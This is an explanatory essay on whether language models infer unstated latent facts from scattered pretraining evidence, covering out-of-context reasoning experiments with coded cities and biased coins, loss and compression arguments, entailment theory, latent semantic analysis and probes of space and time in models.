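# Whether language models infer unstated facts from evidence scattered across their pretraining data

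## Learning a fact that no training document states

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point computes a probability for every token that might come next. The numbers that govern this computation are the model's weights, and the largest current models have more than a trillion of them. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage, they run the model over a huge mixed collection of text (web pages, code, scientific papers) and adjust the weights slightly after each batch to raise the probability of the tokens that actually came next. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller dataset chosen for a purpose, such as teaching the model to answer questions.

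During pretraining, a language model learns most facts by predicting documents that state them, such as the thousands that name Paris as the capital of France. But documents can also contain evidence for facts that none of them states. Suppose a hotel's lift was broken all summer and no review mentions it. A careful reader could still work this out from complaints about the stairs, praise for the ground-floor rooms, and the dates of both. The broken lift is a latent variable, which is a fact or quantity that shapes many documents but is not stated in any of them. Whether language models infer such facts during ordinary pretraining is unsettled, and the clearest demonstrations that they can do anything similar come from fine-tuning.

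### What counts as out-of-context reasoning

Researchers call this kind of inference out-of-context reasoning. A model's context is the prompt plus whatever the model has already written in reply. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) gave the first definition in *Taken out of context*. They define a model as reasoning out of context if a training document affects its answer to a prompt and the connection between the two is not obvious from their wording. In their test, the training documents described an invented chatbot called Pangolin, which replies in German, and named the company that makes it. A model that combined these facts would reply in German to a prompt that mentioned only the company.

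Those documents stated the facts that the model needed. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, dropped that condition and defined inductive out-of-context reasoning, in which the model has to infer the fact itself from many observations. Their definition has three parts:

- a latent state z, which is the hidden fact;
- training documents d₁, d₂, …, dₙ, which the experimenter samples from a function φ_T(z), so that each depends on z and none states it;
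- test questions Q, which the experimenter samples from a different function φ_E(z), and which a model can answer well only if it has learned z.

The test questions must differ in form from the training documents, or a model could pass by getting good at the training exercise. The prompt must also contain no training documents, so that the model can't get the evidence from there. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the same ability more loosely, as picking out patterns that observations in the training data share.

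The term "out-of-context reasoning" is now used more broadly. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a primer by a co-author of both earlier papers, applies it whenever a model reaches a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning and that reasoning does not appear in the context. This definition covers inferring hidden facts, but also mental arithmetic and two-hop questions, which chain together two facts the model already has. A result published as out-of-context reasoning may therefore not involve inferring hidden facts during training.

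### The unnamed cities

In their best-known experiment, Treutlein and colleagues hid the identities of five cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They gave each city a meaningless code such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, on questions about how far the coded cities lay from known ones and in which compass direction. One item asks for the distance between Santiago and City 50337 and gives 11,800 kilometres as the answer. They paired each code with 500 known cities and used two kinds of question in five phrasings each, which makes 5,000 items per code. Comparisons among the coded cities added 45 more per code, for a total of 25,225. They trained the model on the full set once.

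No single training item is enough to identify a city. A distance from Santiago puts City 50337 somewhere on a circle around Santiago, a distance from Sydney gives a second circle, and a third narrows the possibilities to roughly one spot. The distances included a random error of up to 200 kilometres either way, so that the model could not match them against distances it had memorised in pretraining. The training data also left out every known city within 2,000 kilometres of the target city, since a list of near neighbours would have made it too easy to identify.

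The fine-tuned models were then asked which country City 50337 is in, what people eat there, and which city the code stands for. When they had to name the city without answer options or written reasoning, they were correct 56% of the time, excluding refusals, averaged over ten fine-tuning runs with fresh codes in each. On five-option questions about local food, where the wrong options came from neighbouring countries, they put 57% of their probability on the right dish, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-4, the larger model, did considerably better.

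Two features of the set-up helped. Every item began with an explanation that the codes belonged to a GPS company and stood for real cities, so the model never had to discover that there was something to identify. The cities were also famous. When the code stood for Ankara, GPT-3.5 would settle on Istanbul, even with distances to nearby Turkish towns in the data. The paper attributes this to a bias from pretraining towards well-known places, and uses large cities to get around it. The 56% therefore covers cities the model was already inclined to name. However, the baseline for these questions, which measures how readily a model names the right city whatever the code, shows that this inclination alone does not explain the score.

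### Why the authors place the inference in training

A fine-tuned model might arrive at "Paris" in two ways. Fine-tuning might link the code with Paris in the model's weights, or the weights might store many separate distances, which the model recalls and combines when asked. To tell these apart, Treutlein and colleagues put the training items in the prompt of a GPT-3.5 that had not been fine-tuned on them. They used up to 200 items at a time and picked the most informative, those about the city in question and the most populous known cities. The model did no better than the baseline on the city questions. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 200 brought little or no improvement across their tasks.

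If the model cannot locate the city with 200 measurements in its prompt, it is unlikely to manage the harder task of locating it from remembered measurements within a single forward pass, the one run of computation that produces the next token. In that case, the link to Paris was probably already in the weights.

I find no flaw in the logic, but

 the evidence under it is thin in places. The prompt held at most 200 items, against some 5,000 per city in fine-tuning, and the authors made no effort to get the best out of prompting. A newer model, GPT-4o, did better from the prompt than GPT-3.5, though still worse than fine-tuning. The test is also informative only when prompting fails, and on other material it succeeds. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash descriptions of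 fictional celebrities and asked for the name that fitted a description. After fine-tuning on sentences that put the name first, the model scored near zero. With the same sentences in the prompt it scored near the maximum. Where a model can do the work from the prompt, the comparison cannot rule out that it also does the work at answer time.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Treutlein and colleagues were motivated by a concern about pretraining, because a developer who deletes every statement of a dangerous fact from a corpus may leave hints of it behind. They ran no pretraining experiment, but they briefly discussed how realistic data might affect the inference. Such data mixes relevant documents with many irrelevant ones, which could make the inference harder, but it is also more diverse than a special-purpose dataset, which could make it easier. They thought the models of 2024 were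 unlikely to manage such inference in safety-relevant settings, which would require much more complex reasoning. In a post about the paper on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues added that the ability would probably improve with model size. They based this on the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, two models that may differ in more than size.

The most obvious difference between the two settings is the density of relevant evidence. Every item in the city data bore on one of five hidden facts. With 32 items to a batch, each weight update drew on about six statements per city, and the loss was computed only on the answers, which depend on where the city is. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that the larger model was trained on 33 trillion tokens, in batches of up to 94.4 million.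 If 5,045 statements about one city were spread evenly through that corpus, they would be about 6.5 billion tokens apart. At the full batch size, roughly one update in seventy would contain one of them.

The city data also used the same label, "City 50337", for the unknown city in every relevant item, so the model could associate everything it learned with one name. Web text seldom labels an unknown so consistently. The hotel reviews, for example, have no common term for what went wrong. In another task, Treutlein and colleagues removed the label, and GPT-3.5 still beat the baseline but performed poorly in absolute terms.

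Repetition is harder to compare between these experiments and pretraining. Berglund and colleagues found that repeating the same description of a chatbot taught GPT-3 almost nothing it could act on, while rewording some of the copies was enough to lift it above an untrained model. The city data used five phrasings for the same reason. Pretraining corpora are heavily filtered for duplicates, but as *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) points out, near-duplicates and paraphrased templates survive the filtering, and developers now train on their data more than once because good text is scarce. A widely discussed fact will therefore appear in many wordings, while an obscure one may appear in only one, sometimes with a few copies.

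GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris before fine-tuning introduced the label "City 50337". A commenter named Steven, writing under the post by Treutlein and colleagues, argued that this makes the results unsurprising, because the model already has the concept and the ability to talk about it, and fine-tuning only strengthens the connection from the new label to the old concept. He doubted that "reasoning" was the right word. A co-author accepted that such explanations were possible, but replied that models learn to predict the training items much more reliably than they learn to state the hidden fact, so the second ability does not follow automatically from the first. If Steven is right, the experiment provides little evidence about early pretraining, when a model has few concepts to connect anything to. Late pretraining is a closer match, since by then the model has trained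 on most of its corpus and has learned geography.

The last difference is competition from everything else in the corpus. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a mixture of invented biographies and ordinary web text. A model with 410 million weights memorised almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the mixture, but about 80% of the facts when they made up 40%. Longer training did not help much below the threshold. At a 20% share, accuracy stayed near zero even after each biography had appeared about 200 times. Gu, Lyu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. When the biographies' share is too small, a model reduces its prediction error more by using its weights to learn the other text.

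The documents stated these facts outright, so the threshold for unstated facts would seem to be higher. But the threshold falls as models grow, and the largest model in the study had 6.9 billion weights, a small fraction of the size of a current one. The biographies were also random and had no bearing on any other text, whereas an unstated fact may help to predict many documents at once. Some evidence from grammar suggests that thinly spread clues do add up in training. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) examined 15 grammatical phenomena in five models. For each phenomenon, the researchers set aside the sentences that showed it directly, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, and trained again. In every case, accuracy fell further than it did when they removed a matched random group. Grammar leaves traces in far more sentences than any one fact about a hotel does, so the result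 gives some support to the general idea but is weak evidence about particular facts.

### Three explanations for an unstated fact

Suppose we ask a pretrained model what was wrong with the hotel that summer, and it correctly answers that the lift was broken. There are three explanations.

The fact may have been stated somewhere in the training data. A guest may have mentioned the lift in a Dutch review, or a local paper may have reported the repair. This explanation requires the least ability from the model, and it is hard to rule out because nobody can read trillions of tokens and a search for particular words will miss a paraphrase. Evans concedes that researchers often do not know for sure whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or memorised it. Researchers usually choose questions whose answers seem very unlikely to appear anywhere in the data, which reduces the risk but does not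 remove it.

*The model inferred it at answer time.* The weights store the complaints about stairs and the praise for the ground floor separately, but nothing equivalent to "the lift was broken". The model combines them when the question arrives, and may do so in a forward pass or in a chain of thought, the reasoning steps it writes before its answer. Experimenters who want to study what training alone has produced therefore forbid written steps, as Treutlein and colleagues did, but the model can still combine facts within a forward pass.

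*The model inferred it during training.* The weights encode the fact that the lift is broken before anyone asks about it, because representing that fact helps the model predict the reviews. Evans allows that, in certain inductive cases, some of the reasoning could be said to happen during training, as the model finds a way to compress its data. The model should be able to use such a fact to answer many kinds of question without writing out steps. Researchers might also be able to detect it with a probe, a simple model trained to read a quantity from a language model's internal activity.

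A single answer can draw on more than one of these. When GPT-3.5 picked the right dish for City 50337, it had probably learned where the city was during fine-tuning. It had learned in pretraining that the French eat boeuf bourguignon, and it still had to combine the two facts when answering the question.

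## What a model gains by inferring a hidden fact

Pretraining adjusts the weights only to improve predictions, so whether a model infers the broken lift during training should depend partly on how much that fact helps it predict the reviews. Facts that affect a lot of text help the most, most obscure facts help very little, and some conclusions that follow from the corpus do not help at all.

### The gain in loss

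Pretraining works by reducing a number called the loss. At each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that came next. It is zero if the model was certain of that token and grows as the probability falls. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Take one position in the corpus and compare two predictors that both have the preceding text. The first also has the hidden fact z, and gives each possible next token x its true probability, p_z(x). The second lacks z and gives x the probability q(x). On average, the first has a loss of −Σ p_z(x) log p_z(x) and the second a loss of −Σ p_z(x) log q(x), where Σ adds up over all possible tokens. The difference between them is

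D(p_z ‖ q) = Σ p_z(x) log [p_z(x) / q(x)].

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is zero where the two predictions agree and positive everywhere else. If z changes the prediction at N positions in the corpus, and D̄ is the average divergence at those positions, then the total gain from having z is

G = N × D̄.

Suppose a review of the hotel contains the words "we had to take the", and "stairs" comes next 60% of the time if the lift is broken. A model that hasn't learned that the lift is broken might give "stairs" a probability of 10%. If we treat every other continuation as one alternative, the divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.9), or about 0.75 nats. Thirty reviews with one such position each would yield about 23 nats. Having the fact stored in the weights helps less if the broken lift is mentioned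 earlier in the review, because a model without the stored fact would then also give "stairs" a high probability.

### A biased coin in a trillion tokens

The coin task in *Connecting the Dots* makes the arithmetic cleaner. Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that each depended on a single flip of a coin with a meaningless name, such as "KLS". In half of the runs the biased coins favoured one side 70% of the time, and in the other half 80%. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 and the model predicts 0.8, the extra loss on each flip averages

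0.7 × log(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.2) ≈ −0.093 + 0.122 ≈ 0.028 nats.

The first term is negative because the mistaken model does slightly better whenever the coin lands heads. It loses more than that on tails.

Treutlein and colleagues calculate that a learner needs at least 122 flips to tell the two biases apart with 90% confidence, and 200 for 95%. The gain averages 0.028 nats per flip, or about 3.4 nats over 122 flips. Each flip also adds an average of 0.028 to the log odds in favour of the true bias, so the gain per flip equals the evidence per flip. When a hidden fact offers little gain per token, each token therefore also provides little evidence for it, and a model needs many tokens to infer it.

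Suppose the 122 flips are spread through a corpus of a trillion tokens. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, estimated that English carries at least 0.4 nats per character (quoted in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024). At roughly four characters per token, even a perfect predictor would have a loss of about 1.6 trillion nats on this corpus. The coin's 3.4 nats are about two trillionths of that, less than the loss on nine characters of ordinary English.

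A small share of the loss does not by itself prevent learning. Training responds to each token as it comes, and plainly stated facts about obscure people also make up a tiny share. But the gain from a stated fact is concentrated in a few tokens. If a sentence gives someone's birthplace and the model would otherwise have to guess among a thousand equally likely towns, knowing the answer reduces the loss on that name by log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. That is twice the total gain from the coin's 122 flips. The hotel falls in between, since the gain at one telling position in a review equals that from about 27 flips.

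The calculation also describes an ideal learner, and the fine-tuned models were not ideal. The loss on a coin is lowest when the model's probability matches the true one, so Treutlein and colleagues expected the models to settle there. But the models learned far too strong a bias, even after training on 1,500 flips of each coin four times. Treutlein and colleagues estimate that the models learned a probability of about 0.82 for a coin of 0.7 and 0.97 for a coin of 0.8. By the formula above, predicting 0.97 for a coin of 0.8 raises the loss about 0.23 nats a flip above the minimum, while treating the coin as fair would raise it by only 0.19. The researchers do not know the cause, but they suggest that the models' earlier chat training may distort probabilities, or that OpenAI's fine-tuning service does something undisclosed. Pretraining may not have this problem, but the result shows that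 a model can fail to achieve a reduction in loss that is possible in theory.

### Conclusions that no document tests

The loss is summed only over text in the corpus. Suppose one web page names the architect of a town hall and another names the village where the architect was born. Together they imply that someone from that village designed the town hall. If no document in the corpus depends on this fact, a model that has inferred it has the same loss as one that has not. N in the formula is then zero, so the gain is zero however strong the evidence is.

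The broken lift is different because it changes what guests write, so inferring it helps a model predict their text. But if no document states that the lift was broken, training never rewards the model for producing that sentence. Similarly, a model could predict the flips of coin KLS as well as possible and still answer nonsense when asked for the coin's bias, because the corpus contains the flips but never that question.

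The coin results show a gap of this kind. GPT-4 did very well at saying which side a coin favoured or betting on it. When asked whether the bias was 0.7 or 0.8, every model leaned towards 0.8, whichever bias it had trained on. The models trained on 0.8 leaned further, enough for the researchers to sort 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on these questions about the exact figure. Some of this may come from the distorted probabilities rather than from difficulty in reporting them. Treutlein and colleagues tried to separate the two, but the results were inconclusive.

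Pretraining does reward something close to naming hidden facts. A web corpus contains many facts that some documents state and others only reflect, so a model benefits from a general ability to put into words what it has learned from indirect evidence. If the model then applies this ability to a fact that no document states, as GPT-3.5 did with the unnamed cities, the loss on that fact cannot be the reason. The reason must be how the network generalises, which can produce structure that training never directly rewarded.

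### Variables that never appear together

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, studied what happens to conclusions that training never tests. They give the example of a model trained on Wikipedia that has to answer a question about the climate of France's capital. The page on France names the capital and the page on Paris describes the climate, but pages about countries seldom mention the climate of the capital. Let A be the country, B the capital and C the climate. If A is related to C only through B, then

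P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A),

where the sum runs over the possible capitals. Both probabilities on the right concern things that documents mention together. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" can use them one after the other, while a model that answers immediately needs the probability on the left, which it has had no practice in predicting.

Their theorem covers a chain of variables in which each depends on the one before. The training examples show only neighbouring pairs. The authors then look for the predictor q that minimises

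R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q).

Here H is the cross-entropy, the average loss of q on data from the distribution named first. The training data come from p, and u is the uniform distribution over sequences, so the second term pushes q towards treating all values as equally probable. For neighbouring variables both terms apply, and the best q is a mixture of the true probability and the uniform one. For variables that never appear together only the second term applies, so the best direct prediction is uniform and carries no information about how they are related. Going through the intermediate variables recovers part of that relationship and, by the theorem, always gives a smaller bias than direct prediction.

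For example, in a chain of three yes-or-no variables where each matches the one before it 90% of the time, the first and third match 82% of the time. If the mixture gives the truth a weight of 0.9, the model puts each neighbouring match at 86%. It then estimates the chance that the first and third match at about 76% if it works through the middle variable, but at 50% if it predicts the third directly from the first.

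The theorem lets q be any distribution, which amounts to assuming a model with unlimited capacity and no tendency to generalise from one pair of variables to another. Without the second term, every direct prediction for an unseen pair would minimise R equally well. The fall to the uniform distribution therefore comes from the second term, which the authors added. A real network shares its weights across predictions, and only experiments can show what it does with an unseen pair.

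Prystawski and colleagues generated random networks of 100 yes-or-no variables and kept ten in which some distant pairs were strongly related. They drew a million samples from each network. Most samples showed only a small neighbourhood of connected variables, and 25 of the strongly related pairs never appeared together. They then trained a transformer (the standard design for language models) with about 33 million weights on each network's samples for 922 million tokens. The researchers asked the model for the probability of one variable in an unseen pair given the value of the other. The model either answered directly or first generated values for intermediate variables, chosen by the model in one version and by the researchers in another.

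Generating the intermediates brought the model's answers significantly closer to the truth, and intermediates it chose itself worked about as well as the ideal ones. Irrelevant intermediates did not help. Direct prediction improved quickly early in training and then levelled off. For pairs that had appeared together, the model was almost perfect without intermediates.

The paper reports that when the models fail on an unseen pair, their predictions tend towards the marginal, which is the overall frequency of the target variable whatever the other variable's value. The paper's theory does not explain this, since it predicts the uniform distribution instead. The tendency was strongest in a control condition where the variables that appeared together mostly had little influence on each other. In that condition, the mean squared distance between direct predictions and the marginal was only 0.02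 to 0.03. With local samples it was about 0.115, compared with 0.134 for predictions that went through the ideal intermediate variables. So the models trained on local samples were not simply predicting the marginal. They may have learned part of the relationship between the two variables without writing out the intermediate steps, although distance from the marginal does not show that a prediction moved in the right direction.

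If web text resembles these local samples, a pretrained model will often have learned the separate links but combine them better when it writes out the steps than when it answers in a single step. This makes it more likely that models infer hidden facts when answering than during training, at least for conclusions that no training document tests.

### The argument from compression

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued the opposite in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token well means that "you understand the underlying reality that led to ...", because a model has to capture whatever in the world produces the statistics of text in order to compress them.

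*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains that a model's losses on all the tokens of a text add up to the logarithm of one over the probability of the whole text, which is exactly the length of the file that an ideal compressor would make from the model's predictions. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also counts the length of the model's own description, so the full description of a corpus consists of the model and the corpus as compressed with the model's help. A hidden fact is worth including in the model if it shortens the compressed corpus by more than it lengthens the model's description.

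The broken lift might just be worth inferring. Picking out one hotel among a million takes about 14 nats, and picking out one fault among a thousand takes about 7 more. The thirty reviews save about 23 nats, slightly more than the 21 needed. Recording each mention of the stairs separately would take far more, so a single shared cause gives better compression. The coin does not meet the same test, because picking its name out of a million already takes four times as many nats as 122 flips can save. Covering the name alone would take about 490 flips. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how the argument can support inferring one hidden fact and ignoring another.

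Ordinary pretraining does not penalize the first part, because developers fix the number of weights in advance. The pressure to compress comes from the model's limited capacity. Pan and colleagues work out what the best compressor of a given size would store. It would learn syntax first, because syntax helps with every sentence, then common facts, then rarer ones, and it would leave out whatever exceeds its capacity. They tested this by training models on invented facts about individuals, some of whom appeared much more often than others. Each model had a frequency below which it failed to learn the facts even after thorough training, and larger models could learn rarer ones. This agrees with the threshold that Gu, Lyu and colleagues found for biographies mixed into web text.

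Limited capacity can lead a model to infer a hidden fact, because one common cause takes less room to store than many separate details. But if the cause helps predict too few tokens, the model does better to learn neither the cause nor the details. A very large model has room for rarer facts, but it also has room to memorise the details one by one instead of inferring their cause.

The argument has a further gap. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* points out that a good overall compression rate does not in general guarantee that each prediction is accurate. A model can be wrong about the coin and still compress a trillion tokens almost perfectly. Sutskever's claim is most convincing for a model that predicts perfectly, but an actual model can fall well short of that on any particular fact even when its total loss is very low.

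### Entailment and the ideal language model

In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) prove that an ideal model's probabilities could be used to work out whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second is true whenever the first is. For example, "I have two cats" entails "I have a cat", but people rarely say the second right after the first because it adds nothing. Merrill and colleagues show that this habit affects the probabilities of texts.

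Their simplest case assumes speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. Let p(xy) be the probability that a text begins with sentence x followed by sentence y. Then x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), which means that a speaker who has just said x is as likely to say y as to repeat x. A second theorem covers more realistic speakers, who try to be informative and brief. For them, x entails y exactly when

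p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

where $ marks the end of the text. A model that had learned all these probabilities perfectly would contain every entailment between sentences, although nobody had ever labelled one.

The amount of data this requires depends on how the probabilities are obtained. Merrill and colleagues estimate that counting how often texts occur would take about 10¹⁰ training sentences for sentences of four words, roughly the size of GPT-3's corpus, and about 10¹⁷ for sentences of ten words, or ten million such corpora. A language model might need less data because it can estimate the probability of a text it has never encountered. But the test depends on p(yy), the probability that someone says the same thing twice in a row. Such texts are so rare that getting their probability wrong barely affects the loss, and Merrill and colleagues conclude that ordinary training does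 not push a model to estimate them well.

Prystawski and colleagues start from a corpus in which the relevant variables never appear together, so the data do not determine how the variables are related, and unlimited model capacity does not help. Merrill and colleagues assume a model that has learned the probability of every possible text, including texts that no real corpus contains. In their most general theorem, they prove that any semantic relation can be recovered from such a model if, for any two candidate meanings, the probability of some text distinguishes them. A hidden fact that changes what people write would meet the same kind of condition. But if the text that reveals the fact is very rare, a model gains almost nothing by learning it, even though it is recoverable in principle.

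When Merrill and colleagues tried the test on real models in 2024, including GPT-2 and Llama 2, it detected entailment well above chance across several standard datasets, but with the sign reversed. Entailed sentences were more likely to come next than the theory predicted. The researchers then searched books, news and reviews, and found that between about 0.2% and 1.9% of sentences were entailed by the five before them. Speakers who never repeated themselves would have produced fewer than five such sentences in 100,000. The theory had wrongly assumed that speakers avoid redundancy, when real people summarise and explain. On the broad datasets, models with lower loss also did better on the reversed test, which fits the idea that better prediction brings more knowledge of meaning. However, entailment affects sentences throughout a corpus, so it has a far larger N than a fact about one hotel.

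### Hidden variables within one document

Another line of work also describes pretraining as inference about something hidden, but what is hidden changes from one document to the next. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, wanted to explain how a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. They imagine that each training document begins with a random choice of a latent concept, such as the usual pattern of a short biography, in which a name leads to a nationality and then an occupation. The concept governs the rest of the document, so a model predicts better once it has worked out the concept from the opening sentences. At answer time it does the same with the examples in a prompt. In symbols,

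p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept),

which averages the predictions of all possible concepts, weighted by how well each fits the prompt.

Xie and colleagues assume the model has enough data and capacity to fit the pretraining distribution exactly. Even then, its weights hold only the range of possible concepts and how common each is. They cannot hold the next document's concept, because it has not been chosen yet. The broken lift, however, is the same fact in every review, so a model can store it in its weights and use it from one review to the next.

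Suppose a model assigns equal probability to coin biases of 0.7 and 0.8, and a document reports a long run of flips. The model soon infers the bias from the flips, and its expected extra loss over the whole run, compared with a model that had the bias from the start, is at most log 2, or about 0.69 nats. If every document uses a new coin, training cannot remove this extra loss. If a thousand documents use the same coin, a model that infers the bias afresh each time can have an expected extra loss of up to 693 nats in total, and storing the bias in the weights would avoid nearly all of it.

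## Maps, meanings and discoveries recovered from word statistics

A fact that holds across many documents affects which words appear together in them. Psychologists recovered hidden structure from such patterns long before large language models existed, using a method simple enough to work through by hand. Their results, and later ones from language models, are some of the best evidence from natural text that training can recover something no single document contains. But they are also consistent with training merely adding up how often words occur near each other.

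### Word meanings from an encyclopedia

*A Solution to Plato's Problem* (Landauer and Dumais, 1997) proposed that reading a paragraph improves a reader's knowledge even of words it does not contain. The proposal was meant to explain how American 12-year-olds learn 10 to 15 new words a day, mostly by reading. Tests given before and after reading show a gain of only about one word for every 20 paragraphs, which at 50 paragraphs a day accounts for just two or three words.

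They tested this with latent semantic analysis, a method that counts how often each word occurs in each passage and then compresses the table of counts. For a small example, take three hotel reviews and five words:

| Word | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Row after compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| elevator | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| stairs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
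| breakfast | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| coffee | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

The method measures the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their rows. The cosine is 1 if the rows point the same way and 0 if they have nothing in common. "Lift" and "elevator" never occur in the same review, so their similarity in the original table is 0.

The compression step, singular value decomposition, rewrites the table X as a product of three others:

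X = W S Cᵀ.

W gives each word a position on a new set of dimensions, C does the same for each review, and S holds a weight for each dimension. Of the three dimensions here, the one with weight √3 captures what reviews 1 and 2 have in common, the one with weight √2 captures review 3, and the one with weight 1 captures the difference between reviews 1 and 2. Latent semantic analysis drops the dimensions with the smallest weights. If we drop the dimension with weight 1 and multiply the rest back together, we get the right-hand column of the table.

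"Lift" and "elevator" now have identical rows, so their similarity is 1. The compressed table is too small to preserve the difference between reviews 1 and 2, so it keeps only what the two words share, their appearance with "stairs". Their similarity is a by-product of storing the counts in less space, as we would expect from the argument about compression, and nothing in the reviews tests whether it is correct. Such a similarity can also be wrong. If review 2 had contained "suitcase" instead of "elevator", then "lift" and "suitcase" would have had identical rows, and only more text in which "suitcase" appears with other words could separate them.

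Landauer and Dumais applied the method to 30,473 passages from an encyclopedia for young students, with 60,768 different words and an average of 151 words per passage. They adjusted the counts to give less weight to words that occur across many passages, then kept about 300 dimensions. On 80 synonym questions from a test of English for foreign students, the method chose the right answer 64.4% of the time, almost the same as the 64.5% average for applicants to American colleges from non-English-speaking countries.

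Corrected for guessing, the score was 52.5% with about 300 dimensions and 16% without compression. Without compression, two words count as similar only if they occur in the same passages, so most of the 52.5% depends on indirect connections like the one between "lift" and "elevator".

To estimate how much a passage teaches about words it lacks, Landauer and Dumais replaced some of the test words with nonsense words in a chosen number of passages, from an average of 2 up to 22. They also varied the amount of other text from 2,500 passages to the full set. Performance improved with both, and a simple formula fitted the results:

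z = a log(bT) log(cS).

T is the total number of passages, S is the number that contain the word, and a, b and c are constants. The score z measures how much more similar the word is to the right answer than to the wrong ones. For a child who has already read 25,000 such passages, the formula implies that reading one more paragraph adds about 0.05 words to the child's vocabulary from among the words in that paragraph, and 0.15 from among words that are not in it. By this estimate, about three quarters of the method's knowledge of a word comes from passages that don't contain it.

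The figure is a rough extrapolation from 80 test words to all of English. It is also the sum of a huge number of tiny gains. For a word the child has met twice before, reading one more paragraph that doesn't contain it raises the chance of a correct answer by about seven in a million. Even such weak evidence adds up, at least for word meanings, which nearly every passage reflects to some degree.

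### Cities from newspapers, materials from abstracts

The same method can produce a rough map. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, took samples of three to five million words from each of three mid-1990s newspapers. They ran latent semantic analysis on each newspaper separately to measure the similarity of every pair among 50 large American cities. Multidimensional scaling, which arranges items on a plane so that similar ones lie close together, then turned these similarities into a map. They used the cities' real coordinates only to check the finished map.

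The maps' correlation with the cities' true positions was 0.53 for the *Wall Street Journal*, 0.43 for the *Los Angeles Times* and 0.28 for the *New York Times*. Squared, these correlations mean that the maps account for 8% to 28% of the variation in position. Louwerse and Zwaan also asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the cities on a sheet of paper with no borders. The students scored 0.56 on the same measure, barely better than the *Wall Street Journal*. They scored about 0.8 on longitude and latitude separately, well above any of the newspapers.

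Newspaper articles often open with the name of a city followed by its state, so Memphis and Nashville might look similar only because "Tennessee" follows both. Louwerse and Zwaan therefore repeated the study on a web corpus of a trillion words, counting only how often two city names appeared within about five words of each other. This gave a correlation of 0.32, so a map can emerge without state names, but the direct counts needed about 250,000 times as much text to do about as well as the indirect method. In *Grounding the ungrounded* (2014), Recchia found that other measures of co-occurrence improved the estimates.

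Maps of America could in principle partly reflect text that describes the country's geography. Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, tested an invented world and found that co-occurrences of city names in Tolkien's *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predicted where the cities lie in Middle-earth. A story is likely to mention neighbouring places together, since its characters have to travel between them.

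A harder test is to recover something that nobody knew when the text was written. Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, trained word embeddings on the abstracts of published papers. A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. Training adjusts the numbers so that words with similar neighbours get similar numbers. The embeddings reflected the structure of the periodic table and relations between materials' structure and properties, although the researchers supplied no explicit chemical knowledge.

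They then used the embeddings to recommend materials for particular uses, including thermoelectrics, which convert heat into electricity. They report that the method could recommend materials several years before their discovery. As with "lift" and "elevator", a compound's name can end up close to the word "thermoelectric" even if no abstract mentions both, because both appear near the same words, such as the names of related compounds and properties.

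This design handles leakage (the answer appearing in the training data) better than most, because abstracts written before a discovery cannot report it. The same logic applies to language models trained only on text from before a cutoff date. But chemists read the same abstracts, and they choose what to test partly by its resemblance to what has worked before. A ranking that matches later discoveries may therefore partly predict which compounds chemists will try next. In Berkeley Lab's announcement of the study, Jain, a member of the team, suggested using the method to find materials that people should study but haven't. Experiments on those materials would be more informative, especially if the researchers also reported how many highly ranked compounds turned out to be poor thermoelectrics.

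### Space and time in language models

The methods so far are much simpler than a large language model. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, asked whether language models also learn maps. They built six datasets. Three contained the names of places in the whole world, the United States and New York City. The other three contained historical figures from the past 3,000 years with their years of death, works of art and entertainment since the 1950s with their release dates, and news headlines from 2010 to 2020 with their publication dates.

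They ran these names through Llama-2 and Pythia models and recorded the internal activations at every layer. They then trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude, or the date, from the activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results, so it can do little computation of its own. The probes recovered both places and dates.

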